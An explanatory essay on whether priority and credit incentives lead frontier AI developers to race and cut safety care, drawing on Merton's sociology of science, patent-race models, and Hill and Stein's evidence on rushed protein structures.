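# Do credit and priority incentives drive dangerous racing among frontier AI developers?

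## What is a race for priority, and when is it dangerous?

A race for priority is a contest between people or organisations working on the same problem who each want what sociologists of science call priority, which is recognition as the first to solve it. Under the priority rule, a custom in science, most or all of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever announces it first, so a rival who reaches the same result a month later can get very little for years of good work. Scientists who lose out this way say that the winner has "scooped" them.

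AI companies have started to run such races too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A dispute over credit overshadowed the result, as Mills reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun the work a week before its announcement, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of the prize problems. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They complained that AI companies often announce solutions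 "in a rush", which leaves no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work.

A hasty write-up mostly harms mathematics. The larger worry is that the same wish to be first might lead frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached, to skimp on the safety of their systems.

Racing means moving faster than one would if rivals could not get there first. A company that hurries only because it or its customers are impatient is not racing, since it would hurry just as much without rivals. Care means the time and resources spent on making work sound or safe rather than on finishing sooner. Racing is dangerous when it reduces care and so raises the risk of serious harm, including harm to outsiders. An identical incentive could make two teams of astronomers hurry to announce the same planet, which may lead to a poor paper, or make two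 laboratories hurry to culture the same virus, which may start an outbreak.

### Four links in the argument

The claim that credit pushes frontier developers into dangerous racing has four parts, and it needs all of them:

1. Being first earns a disproportionate reward.
2. Developers want that reward enough to act on it.
3. Getting there sooner means taking less care.
4. The resulting harm is serious, and some of it falls on others.

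Writers on AI risk often assume that the winner's reward is disproportionate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, likens AI development to a winner-take-all contest. In ordinary science, the winner may get only a larger share of the credit. An astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) said that the first paper published gets more citations than the other one. If runners-up get nearly as much credit as winners, there is little reason to race, and the argument that priority incentives drive dangerous racing fails. Economists have measured the gap in credit between winners and runners-up in biology.

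Wanting the reward is harder to pin down, because companies enjoy acclaim whether or not they would give anything up for it. If developers routinely withheld results that would win them praise in order to protect a technical lead, or worked just as fast on projects they never meant to publish, credit would look like a pleasant by-product. It also matters who wants the credit, since it can go to a person, a team or a company. A researcher may care intensely about a theorem that the company's finance department regards as advertising.

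It seems obvious that people take less care when they hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that a developer that ignores safety can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) sooner and more easily than one that insists on a safe system. Among the astronomers interviewed, a postdoctoral researcher reported being able to tell when colleagues had rushed a paper, because they left out important information about how they had used the data. But the interviewees blamed several pressures, including the need for output and the deadlines for telescope time, so their testimony does not isolate the effect of rivals.

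Competition need not make developers less careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. A developer that expects to pay for damage or lose customers after a failure may compete better by working carefully. Evidence that careful teams finish as early as careless ones would break the link between speed and danger. So would evidence that rushing harms only exposition and citation, since a missing bibliography is only weak evidence that a developer skipped a safety test.

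*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, divides the calculation behind racing into discounting, the hazard externality and a contest part. Discounting is the ordinary preference for having a reward sooner, which a developer has even without rivals. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, so the developer ignores it. The contest part comes from the prize for beating a rival, which includes credit.

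A simplified sum shows how the pieces fit. Let *R* be what winning is worth to a developer and *q* the amount by which cutting care raises its chance of winning. Let *h* be the amount by which cutting care raises the chance of a disaster, *D* the total damage from that disaster, and *s* the share of the damage that the developer would bear. A developer who looks only to its own account cuts care when

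*q* × *R* > *h* × *s* × *D*.

In an example with invented figures, winning is worth $1 billion to a developer, and taking less care raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. Taking less care also adds one percentage point to the chance of a $50 billion disaster, and the developer would pay for 5 per cent of the damage. On average, taking less care brings the developer $100 million and costs it $25 million, so it goes ahead. The average cost to everybody, including the developer, is $500 million. If the developer had to pay for all of the damage, it would not take less care.

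The argument therefore weakens if the likely damage is small, or if the developer bears nearly all of it. Even if a catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else, its owners would be weighing only their own loss, not everyone else's.

### Why scientists fight over priority

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of priority in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He began with the many quarrels over it. Newton fought Hooke over optics and celestial mechanics, and Leibniz over the calculus. Cavendish, Watt and Lavoisier all had claims to the discovery that water is a compound. Merton argued that bystanders joined such disputes because they saw a rule being broken and took it as a moral matter. He did not accept vanity as the explanation, since Cavendish was shy and Watt unassertive, and other scientists with little or nothing to gain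 drew them into the dispute over water.

The rule follows from the goal of science, which Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, took to be the extension of certified knowledge. Knowledge grows only when somebody adds something new, so scientists prize originality. But a published discovery belongs to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps no special right to use or dispose of it. The discoverer is left with recognition and esteem, which Merton described as the scientist's "sole property right" in a discovery. Concern with priority is then a "normal" response, because a scientist who insists on having been first is defending that right. By 1957 Merton had developed this into a theory of how science allocates rewards to those who live up to its norms. *The reward system of science* treats recognition in that theory as material as well as symbolic.

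Quarrels are common also because rivals so often arrive together. In 1961 Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently or would have done so. The discoveries that only one person ever made are, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, the ones "requiring special explanation". If he was even roughly right, the reward for priority is badly out of scale with the service. A scientist who wins by a month may take nearly all of the credit, while the world gets the discovery one month earlier than it would have anyway. (The priority rule has its defenders, who look at what it does for effort and disclosure across science as a whole.)

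Racing for priority is not new in science. James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure was frank about his wish to beat rivals, and some readers concluded that a new kind of scientist had appeared. Merton (1968), in *Behavior patterns of scientists*, called that belief a mythology.

The desire for priority can conflict with two of the norms that Merton described in 1942. One is "communism", by which he meant that scientific findings belong to the community and should not be kept secret. Because recognition depends on publication, the desire for priority encourages scientists to share a result once they have it. Before then, it can encourage secrecy, because anything they tell a rival may help the rival finish first.

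*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes earlier models in which researchers who fear losing the race for a major finding publish partial results along the way to get what credit they can. In the paper's own model, publishing partial results can slow the solution of important problems and leave society worse off. Scientists' incentives can lead them to share either more or less than is best for society.

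The other norm is disinterestedness, which Merton distinguished from altruism. He thought that scientists have every sort of motive, and that science is distinctive because the institution controls how they act on those motives, with fellow experts checking the results. He granted that an emphasis on priority may tempt people to eclipse their rivals "by illicit means", but he thought expert scrutiny left them little room to do so. In 1957 he took the strain more seriously, listing symptoms from secretiveness and false charges of plagiarism to, in rare cases, fabricated data. Decent people felt the strain too, including Darwin, who told the geologist Charles Lyell in 1856 that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority but would be vexed if anyone published his doctrines before him.

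Expert scrutiny has limits that matter for AI companies. Merton expected trouble where scientists deal with laypeople, who cannot check their claims, and a company that announces a result by press release is addressing customers and investors as well as experts. In an article on the Leiden Declaration, a set of minimum standards for scientific integrity in mathematics, UC San Diego says technology firms have strong incentives to claim breakthroughs prematurely because they are under constant pressure to outpace competitors. Even when experts do examine a result, they check whether it is true, and a correct proof doesn't show how carefully a company tested the system that found it.

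### Credit, patents and commercial lead

Scientific credit is only one of the things a winner can get. To earn it, a discoverer has to disclose the result, and everyone else may then use it. A team that loses a race for credit misses out on the recognition but can start on the next problem with the same knowledge as the winner.

A patent also requires the inventor to disclose how the invention works, but in return the state lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling it, usually for twenty years from the application. A rival who independently invents the same thing a little later usually cannot use or sell it. Merton thought patents were incompatible with the communal norm of science because they confer rights of "use and, often, nonuse". He noted that some scientists had patented their work to make sure the public could use it.

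A company can hold a commercial lead without disclosing its methods or having a legal right to exclude anyone. If it has the best model, it can sell access and keep its methods as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the owner protects by keeping it confidential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists market share, the best talent and data, and the ability to set industry standards as possible benefits of such a lead. Rivals may copy the product if they can work out how, but they might never do so.

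An AI company can get scientific credit and still keep its commercial lead. To be recognized for proving a theorem, it must publish the proof, but not the model that produced it. Merton described a bargain in which scientists give up control of a discovery in return for esteem. The company makes that bargain only for the proof, which is the part of its work it can most easily give away.

Credit is given for a particular result. Prestige is the general standing that a person or company builds up from many such credits, and it attracts staff, customers, investors and influence. A company may therefore have commercial reasons to pursue a result that earns no money itself. Prestige also affects later credit, because scientists tend to give the more eminent of two colleagues more recognition for much the same work.

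### What would change without credit?

Credit is one of several competing explanations for AI racing. Developers may want revenue, or strategic power from capabilities that would let them or their government dominate others. They may also believe that their own company is the safest one to win, and so feel a duty to hurry. Anthropic has argued that safety-minded developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. Or governments may be driving the pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presumes that the contestants are the United States and China, and warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

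Much of the writing on the AI race is about these other rewards. For instance, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) opens with the benefits of being first to "develop, deploy, or control" a technology and the accompanying pressure to accept more risk. A developer could get all of those benefits without receiving any credit, so evidence that companies race, even dangerously, does not by itself show that they do it for credit.

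To separate the explanations, we can imagine that nobody could learn which company or researcher had reached a result first, but that AI companies could still sell the same products to the same customers and governments still had the same fears. Credit contributes to dangerous racing if, and only if, developers would then slow down or test more thoroughly. Bitter quarrels over credit are not enough to show that they would.

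Prestige makes it harder to separate the incentive for credit from the commercial incentive, since a company earns some of its revenue only because it is known for being first. It makes sense to count that revenue toward the credit incentive, and whatever the company would earn from the quality of its products alone toward the commercial one.

Whether removing credit would change a developer's decision depends on the value of the rest of the prize as well as the value of the credit. In the earlier example, winning was worth $1 billion, but any prize above $250 million would have led the developer to take less care. Credit, along with everything that prestige brings, would have to make up at least three quarters of the prize for its removal to change the decision. If the prize were $260 million, removing just $10 million of credit could change it. Real developers choose how much care to take,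 not just whether to take it, so removing credit might also slow them somewhat.

Nobody can run this experiment on a whole industry, so the evidence has to come from cases where credit and the other rewards diverge. Pure mathematics is one of the better cases, because a company cannot sell a theorem. Credit and commercial reward are still not fully separate there. The Fields medallists objected that AI companies treat mathematical problems "as a benchmark", and a good benchmark score helps to sell the model.

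## What do patent-race models say about speed and care?

Economists have modeled races between inventors mathematically since at least the 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize. Most of these models are winner-take-all, meaning the first to finish gets the whole reward. Scientific credit would work the same way if people applied the priority rule strictly. The models explain fairly clearly why rivals hurry and when they stop. They usually leave out care, but it is not hard to add.

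### Buying a chance of finishing first

The basic model comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Several identical firms are trying to make the same invention:

1. At the outset, each firm decides how much to spend on research.
2. Its spending buys a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year needs ten years on average.
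3. The first firm to succeed collects the prize. The others get nothing, and nobody gets their spending back.

If the firms succeed independently of each other, their hazard rates add up, so two firms with a rate of 0.1 per year each will produce the invention in five years on average. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate, so a firm with a rate of 0.2 against a rival's 0.1 wins two times in three.

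Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, wrote a firm's expected profit as

*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*).

Here *x* is the firm's own hazard rate, *X* is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, *V* is the prize, *r* is the rate at which firms discount later rewards, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of hazard rate *x*.

A firm that spends more brings the invention forward and lowers its rivals' chances of winning. Both effects benefit the firm, but the second is only a transfer from its rivals. Firms therefore spend more in total than they would if they could agree on a budget. Loury concluded that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society, and that too many firms enter.

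*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) works through an example in which two competing firms each put in about twice the effort that would maximise their joint profit. The invention arrives after three years on average, compared with nearly six if the firms acted together. But each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the race is worth about 12 per cent less to the two firms combined than acting together would be.

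It does not follow that society loses. Consumers and other inventors often benefit from an invention too, and the firms ignore those benefits. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return to society was 56 per cent, against 25 per cent for the innovator. Overspending from the firms' point of view could still be too little from everyone else's. (He also gives reasons why the private reward might exceed the social one, such as companies that surround an invention with patents to block improvements by others.)

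### Do more rivals make each firm try harder?

In Loury's model, each firm spends less on research when another rival joins the race, because it pays for all of its research at the start and the new rival lowers its chance of earning the money back. Total effort still rises, and the invention arrives sooner.

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), Lee and Wilde changed one assumption and reversed the result. Their firms pay a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost, such as salaries, until somebody wins. Each firm weighs winning at once against staying in the race. An extra rival makes staying in less attractive, because somebody else may well win, so each firm spends more to raise its hazard rate.

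Vickers thought it misleading to call these results opposites, since one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. A firm in Lee and Wilde's model may spend faster when it has more rivals but spend less in total, because the race ends sooner. Vickers also modelled firms with both kinds of cost, buying laboratories in advance and paying researchers as they work, and found that the effect of an extra rival could go either way. AI companies have both kinds of cost, so theory alone cannot establish that another competitor would make each existing one hurry more.

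### What a head start does

No firm can be ahead in either of these models. A firm that has worked for five years without success has the same chance of succeeding tomorrow as one that started this morning, if both spend at the same rate. Vickers remarked that these are not really models of races.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model firms that build up experience, which improves their chances of winning. They assume that the research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both keep going to the end. In their first example, a firm that starts even slightly earlier than its rival faces no competition. If both firms stayed in, the leader would always have more experience, so it would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower would still expect a loss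 at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even though it might have won by luck.

This result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues described two ways a follower could overtake. In one, research has two stages, and a follower who is lucky in the first reaches the second before the leader. The former leader may then be the one to drop out.

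The other is for firms to learn of each other's progress one period late. In this version, a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than double the cost. Near the end of the race, firms that are level both take double steps. A firm one step behind sometimes takes a double step and sometimes gives up, so the leader has to take double steps some of the time in case the follower does. A follower two steps behind quits, and the leader slows to single steps.

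When firms are level, a larger prize makes them sprint for more of the race. It also makes sprinting more likely when they are one step apart, but has no effect when the gap is two steps. The sooner firms learn of a rival's progress, the smaller the lead needed to end the contest, so secrecy helps to keep a race going. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall.

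Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck, in which two players take turns to move towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The lead needed to win depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. A player that values the prize much more than its rival can make the rival give up, even when the rival is closer to the line.

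When luck is added to the model, the follower no longer gives up entirely. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches much the same result for a race with two stages. When rivals are level, the next success is worth a lot because it makes one of them the clear favourite. It matters less when the gap is wide, because the leader will probably win anyway and the follower would still be behind after one more success.

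Vickers calculated the efforts for a race with three stages. They are shown here as multiples of the prize:

| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A leader with one stage left more than doubles its effort if the follower moves up from three stages left to two. At that point the leader still has about an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the follower then draws level, both go faster than at any other time in the race.

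Experiments with people playing for money give some support to the prediction that close races are the most intense, but seem to give less to the prediction that leaders put in more effort than followers. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model and found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were a long way behind. In a newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was highest when players were tied, as the theory predicts.

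### A contest with numbers

A simplified version of Loury's model shows how much the division of the prize matters. Suppose delay does not reduce the prize's value and each unit of spending adds one unit to a lab's hazard rate. A lab's expected profit is then the prize times its share of total spending, minus its own spending.

Two labs compete for a prize of 100. If one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first lab's expected profit is

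100 × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

If a lab spends *a* and its rival spends *b*, one more unit of spending raises the lab's expected winnings by about 100 × *b* / (*a* + *b*)². The lab should keep spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Because the labs are identical, both spend the same amount, *e*. The condition becomes 100 / (4*e*) = 1, so each lab spends 25.

Each then has an even chance of winning 100 and an expected profit of 25. If both had spent 1, each would still have had an even chance, but an expected profit of 49. That arrangement wouldn't be stable, because a lab whose rival spends 1 can raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent by spending 9.

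Now suppose that the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Each lab is sure of at least 40, so they are really competing over the remaining 20. In general, if the winner's share is *θ* (theta) and the prize is *V*, the gap between winning and losing is *θV* − (1 − *θ*)*V*, or (2*θ* − 1)*V*. Putting the gap in place of 100 in the earlier calculation gives

effort = (2*θ* − 1)*V* / 4.

With *θ* at 0.6, each lab spends 5. The total prize is unchanged, but spending has fallen by four fifths and each lab's expected profit has risen from 25 to 45. Doubling the total prize to 200, split 120 to 80, would raise spending to only 10 each. Spending depends on the gap between the first and second prizes, so a field can offer large rewards without much racing.

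If the winner takes all and there are *n* labs, the same reasoning implies that each lab spends (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*² and that together they spend (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*. For a prize of 100, three labs spend about 22 each, or 67 in total. Five labs spend 16 each, or 80 in total, which leaves 20 as profit for the five to share. As in Loury's model, each lab spends less as rivals arrive, but the group spends more.

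All of this spending is wasteful only because the example assumes that it doesn't matter when the discovery comes. If an earlier discovery were useful, some of the spending would be worthwhile.

### Adding care

In the models described so far, a lab that hurries loses only money. In a 2021 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Ouellette pointed out that many models of innovation races omit the quality of the work.

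To include care, suppose that each of two labs also decides how many months to spend on safety testing before it announces its result. The first month of testing saves a lab 24 in expected losses from accidents, the second saves 22, the third 20, and so on down to 2 for the twelfth. Each month also lowers the lab's chance of finishing first by five percentage points. That last figure is the contest sensitivity, or how much a head start raises a competitor's chance of winning the prize. A lab will test for another month only if

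saving from the month > contest sensitivity × gap between first and second place.

If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, the gap is 20, and a month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 1. Both labs test for all twelve months. If the winner gets all 100, a month's delay lowers the expected payoff by 5, and both labs stop testing after ten months. If the winner gets 300 and the loser nothing, it lowers the expected payoff by 15, and they stop after five.

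Because both labs cut testing by the same amount, each still wins half the time and gains nothing from the cut. With a prize of 300, each takes on 56 in expected losses that testing would have prevented. Both would be better off under a common rule (a limit on speed that binds every competitor at once) requiring twelve months of testing.

These are only the losses that fall on the labs. If outsiders instead bear two thirds of the losses, the first month of testing is worth only 8 to the lab, and with a prize of 100 the lab stops testing after five months. In this example, shifting two thirds of the losses to outsiders has the same effect on testing as tripling the prize.

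### When a larger prize does not reduce care

The example assumes that a lab keeps its prize after an accident. If it would lose the prize, a larger prize also gives the lab more to protect. Suppose a lab has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and a 60 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. Another month of testing would lower the first chance to 45 per cent and raise the second to 70 per cent. The extra month is worthwhile because it raises the lab's chance of winning and keeping the prize from 30 to 31.5 per cent. This is true whether the prize is 100 or 300. If testing also costs money, a larger prize makes the lab more willing to pay for it.

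How much this helps depends on whether people notice the accident and then take the prize away. A mathematician whose proof turns out to be wrong loses the credit for it. But a company whose model proves a theorem correctly would presumably keep the credit even if the model later caused harm elsewhere.

A larger prize also does no harm where care doesn't slow a lab down. Suppose that skipping a month of checks leaves a 30 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would take four months to fix. Skipping them saves one month but adds an average of 1.2 months of repairs, so a lab in a hurry should run the checks. Or a separate team might do the testing without delaying the announcement. The contest sensitivity of that testing is then zero, so the size of the prize doesn't affect it. Racing threatens further tests that make a system safer but don't help the lab finish sooner.

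### How credit differs from a patent

Scientific credit doesn't fit the winner-take-all assumption of patent-race models, because runners-up often get some of it. In the two-lab contest, each lab's spending falls from 25 to 20 if the runner-up gets a tenth of the credit, and to 12.5 if it gets a quarter. The economists Hill and Stein have measured the runner-up's share in structural biology.

Too much sharing can slow invention. In Doraszelski's model, if the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, and so earns just as much, each firm would rather let the other do the work. The firms put in a little over half the effort that would be best for them jointly, and the invention takes about seven years on average when four would be better. Effort is too high when losing the race is worth less to a firm than still being in it, and too low when losing is worth more.

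Between these extremes there are many ways to get the right amount of effort. In another of Doraszelski's examples, a planner could roughly halve the winner's prize and give the loser nothing, or leave the winner's prize alone and pay the loser about four fifths as much. Firms end up poorer under the first option and richer under the second, which someone has to fund. A government can fund a second prize, but creating more credit is harder. Ouellette thought it plausible that the total amount of credit is fixed, in which case giving more to the runner-up leaves less for the winner. Researchers might then do more careful work but start fewer projects.

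Most patent-race models end when somebody wins, but a scientist or company that wins credit goes on to compete again with more prestige. Vickers examined a series of patent races and noted that sophisticated firms would consider how each race affects later ones. If prestige helps a lab win next time, the gap between first and second place is larger than the difference in credit for any one result, so sharing that credit with the runner-up may leave most of the gap in place.

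## How much care do people give up when they race?

It is usually hard to tell whether racing makes people careless, because outsiders cannot see how much care went into a piece of work. Structural biology is an exception, because a public archive records when each team finished working out a protein's three-dimensional shape and how good its answer was. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to measure how the quality of the work changes when scientists expect competition.

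The rewards in this field are also close to pure credit. In their companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) point out that US law does not allow patents on natural proteins, and that patents on protein structures were rare even before a 2013 Supreme Court ruling. A team that solves a structure first mostly gains a better publication, more citations and a stronger reputation.

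### When to stop improving a project

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same problem without seeing each other's progress. Each first invests in getting the project started, which in structural biology means growing usable crystals of the protein. Investing more improves the odds but does not guarantee success. A scientist who gets that far then chooses how many months, *m*, to spend improving the work before publishing it. Apart from the ordinary preference for having a reward sooner, the aim is to maximise

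*P* × *Q*(*m*) × *S*(*m*).

*P* is the project's potential, or what a perfect version would be worth. *Q* is quality, the fraction of that potential the scientist achieves, and each extra month of work adds less to it than the month before. *S* is the share of the credit the scientist can expect. It falls the longer the scientist works, because a rival has more time to publish first. As in the split-prize contest, the loser may still get some of the credit.

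Another month is worthwhile if it raises quality by a larger percentage than it lowers the expected share of the credit. *P* has dropped out of this comparison. A more important project makes good work more valuable and winning more valuable in the same proportion, so importance alone gives nobody a reason to hurry. (In the earlier example of two labs testing for safety, a bigger prize did reduce care, because the losses from accidents stayed the same size.)

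The model predicts that scientists do the most hurried work on the most important problems. They invest more in starting important projects, so each scientist is more likely to have a competitor and has more reason to publish early.

### Important proteins got worse structures

The archive is the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication. To determine a structure, a scientist usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them, then adjusts a computer model of the atoms until it fits the data. A scientist in a hurry can settle for a mediocre crystal or stop adjusting the model early.

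Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: the resolution of the X-ray data, which is like the resolution of a photograph; how well the model predicts data the scientist set aside while building it; and how often the protein's backbone bends at angles rare in real proteins. The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

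To measure each structure's potential, they predicted how many citations it would attract, using only what a scientist could have known in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained about 18 per cent of the variation in the papers' actual citation rankings.

They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, among about 16,000 that nobody had solved before. They counted a protein as part of a race if a second team had already deposited its own structure when the first team's became public. High-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that took roughly 22 months, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If scores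 follow a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person, those on important proteins were still lower in quality by about half a standard deviation, so a preference for glamorous proteins among careless scientists does not seem to fully explain the gap. The difference in speed, however, was no longer statistically significant. Important proteins might also be harder to solve, but this probably explains little of the gap, because adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth.

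### Scientists with less to gain from priority

Scientists who cared less about being first provide a better test of whether important proteins are simply harder to solve. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural-genomics consortia have been solving large numbers of protein structures to give other researchers a broad map of protein shapes. Only 19 per cent of their structures came with a published paper, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary university and company labs. If difficulty is the explanation, the consortia should have struggled with important proteins as much as other labs did.

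Hill and Stein found that ordinary labs and the consortia did about equally good work on the least important proteins. As importance rose, quality fell faster in the ordinary labs, and the gap was 0.4 standard deviations wider at the top of the scale. Ordinary labs also spent less time on important proteins, while the consortia spent slightly more.

The quality of the consortia's work also fell, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That may be because important proteins are a bit harder, or because the consortia cared somewhat about credit. Hill and Stein therefore consider 0.4 a conservative estimate of competition's effect.

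The consortia also differed from ordinary labs in having larger teams and working mostly on smaller, less studied proteins. They finished over a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom had a paper to write, yet their work was no worse. People can finish sooner without taking less care if there is other work they can skip.

Hill and Stein's direct comparison of proteins that had been in a race with proteins that had not fits the argument less well. The racers finished about five months sooner, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise in the comparison, because scientists hurry when they fear a rival, and many who feared one turned out not to have one.

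To get around the noise, they used the fact that human proteins attract more races than other proteins do, presumably because of their medical uses. They estimate that the extra competition for human proteins shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. But noise should shrink the estimated effects on time and quality by roughly the same factor. This correction made the time estimate 12 times larger and the quality estimate nearly 400 times larger, so noise cannot be the only reason the estimates changed. Perhaps better teams end up in races, or human proteins have worse structures for some other reason. The comparison with the consortia is stronger evidence.

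Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that a rival was very unlikely. Those expecting a rival said they would submit a paper after 11 months, and the others said 17. Those expecting a rival also planned fewer checks, but they scored only 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code. The difference was between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating the main experiment and running extra ones.

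If those answers are honest, most of the saved time came from something other than skipping checks. But scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, even in an anonymous survey. More than 8,000 researchers in other fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, answered the same questions with broadly similar results, although fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

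### What the poor structures cost

Other scientists later repaired most of the damage. Hill and Stein found that the best version of each protein structure anyone eventually deposited closed about three quarters of the gap between the ordinary labs' first attempts and what the consortia would probably have achieved.

The repairs were expensive because improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Because of racing, the field paid for a poor structure and then a good one, when it could have paid only for the good one. The waste is therefore roughly the cost of the poor structure, which Hill and Stein put at about $120,000. Using a range of $80,000 to $160,000 per structure and 19,000 to 55,000 unnecessary repeats, they estimated a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

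The top of that range is probably too high. It includes every repeated structure, though only about 20,000 were better than the original. Even the bottom of the range assumes that none of the repeats would have happened without racing, but better equipment would presumably have prompted some anyway.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the harm from waiting for better structures. It took 3.1 years on average for somebody to improve on a structure. Drug designers need good structures, and by one common standard for drug design, about 35 per cent of the ordinary labs' structures had too low a resolution. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from having a rough structure sooner. Hill and Stein do not claim to know how much competition would be best for science.

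In the early days of structural biology, scientists usually avoided these races by leaving a protein alone once somebody else had grown crystals of it. This let them compete over the uncertain part of the work and then take their time over the rest. The custom broke down as the field grew and ran short of unsolved structures.

### How much does the loser lose?

To measure what is at stake in a race, Hill and Stein looked for pairs of teams that had independently finished the same work. The archive keeps a deposited structure secret until its paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposited structures of the same protein before either became public, neither could have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

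In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on a protein complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team caught up and deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team did. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden paper appeared two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

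These races were far from winner-take-all, since the losing paper got on average 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 per cent of their combined total. The losing paper was also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the citation gap came from appearing in a less prominent journal, since the gap between winners and losers in the same journal was only about 4 per cent.

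Winners were somewhat more likely to come from top universities, so their reputations may explain a little of the gap. Their structures were almost identical in quality to the losers', so they did not win by doing sloppier work than their rivals. Quality would be similar whether both sides cut corners equally, as the labs did in the earlier testing example, or neither side cut any.

Reputation strongly affected each team's share of the credit. A prominent team that beat a little-known one received 65 per cent of their combined citations, while a little-known team that beat a prominent one received only 46 per cent, less than the team it beat.

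Scientists seem to believe losing is much worse than this. In 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project, and 822 responded. The table compares their average answers with what happened in the archive as a whole and in the cases most like the imagined project.

| | What scientists expected | All cases | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
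| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by the loser | 59% | 21% | 14% |

These scientists expected a rival to reduce their citations by about 16 per cent, calculated as the chance of losing multiplied by the size of the loss. In the most similar cases, the figure was about 1 per cent.

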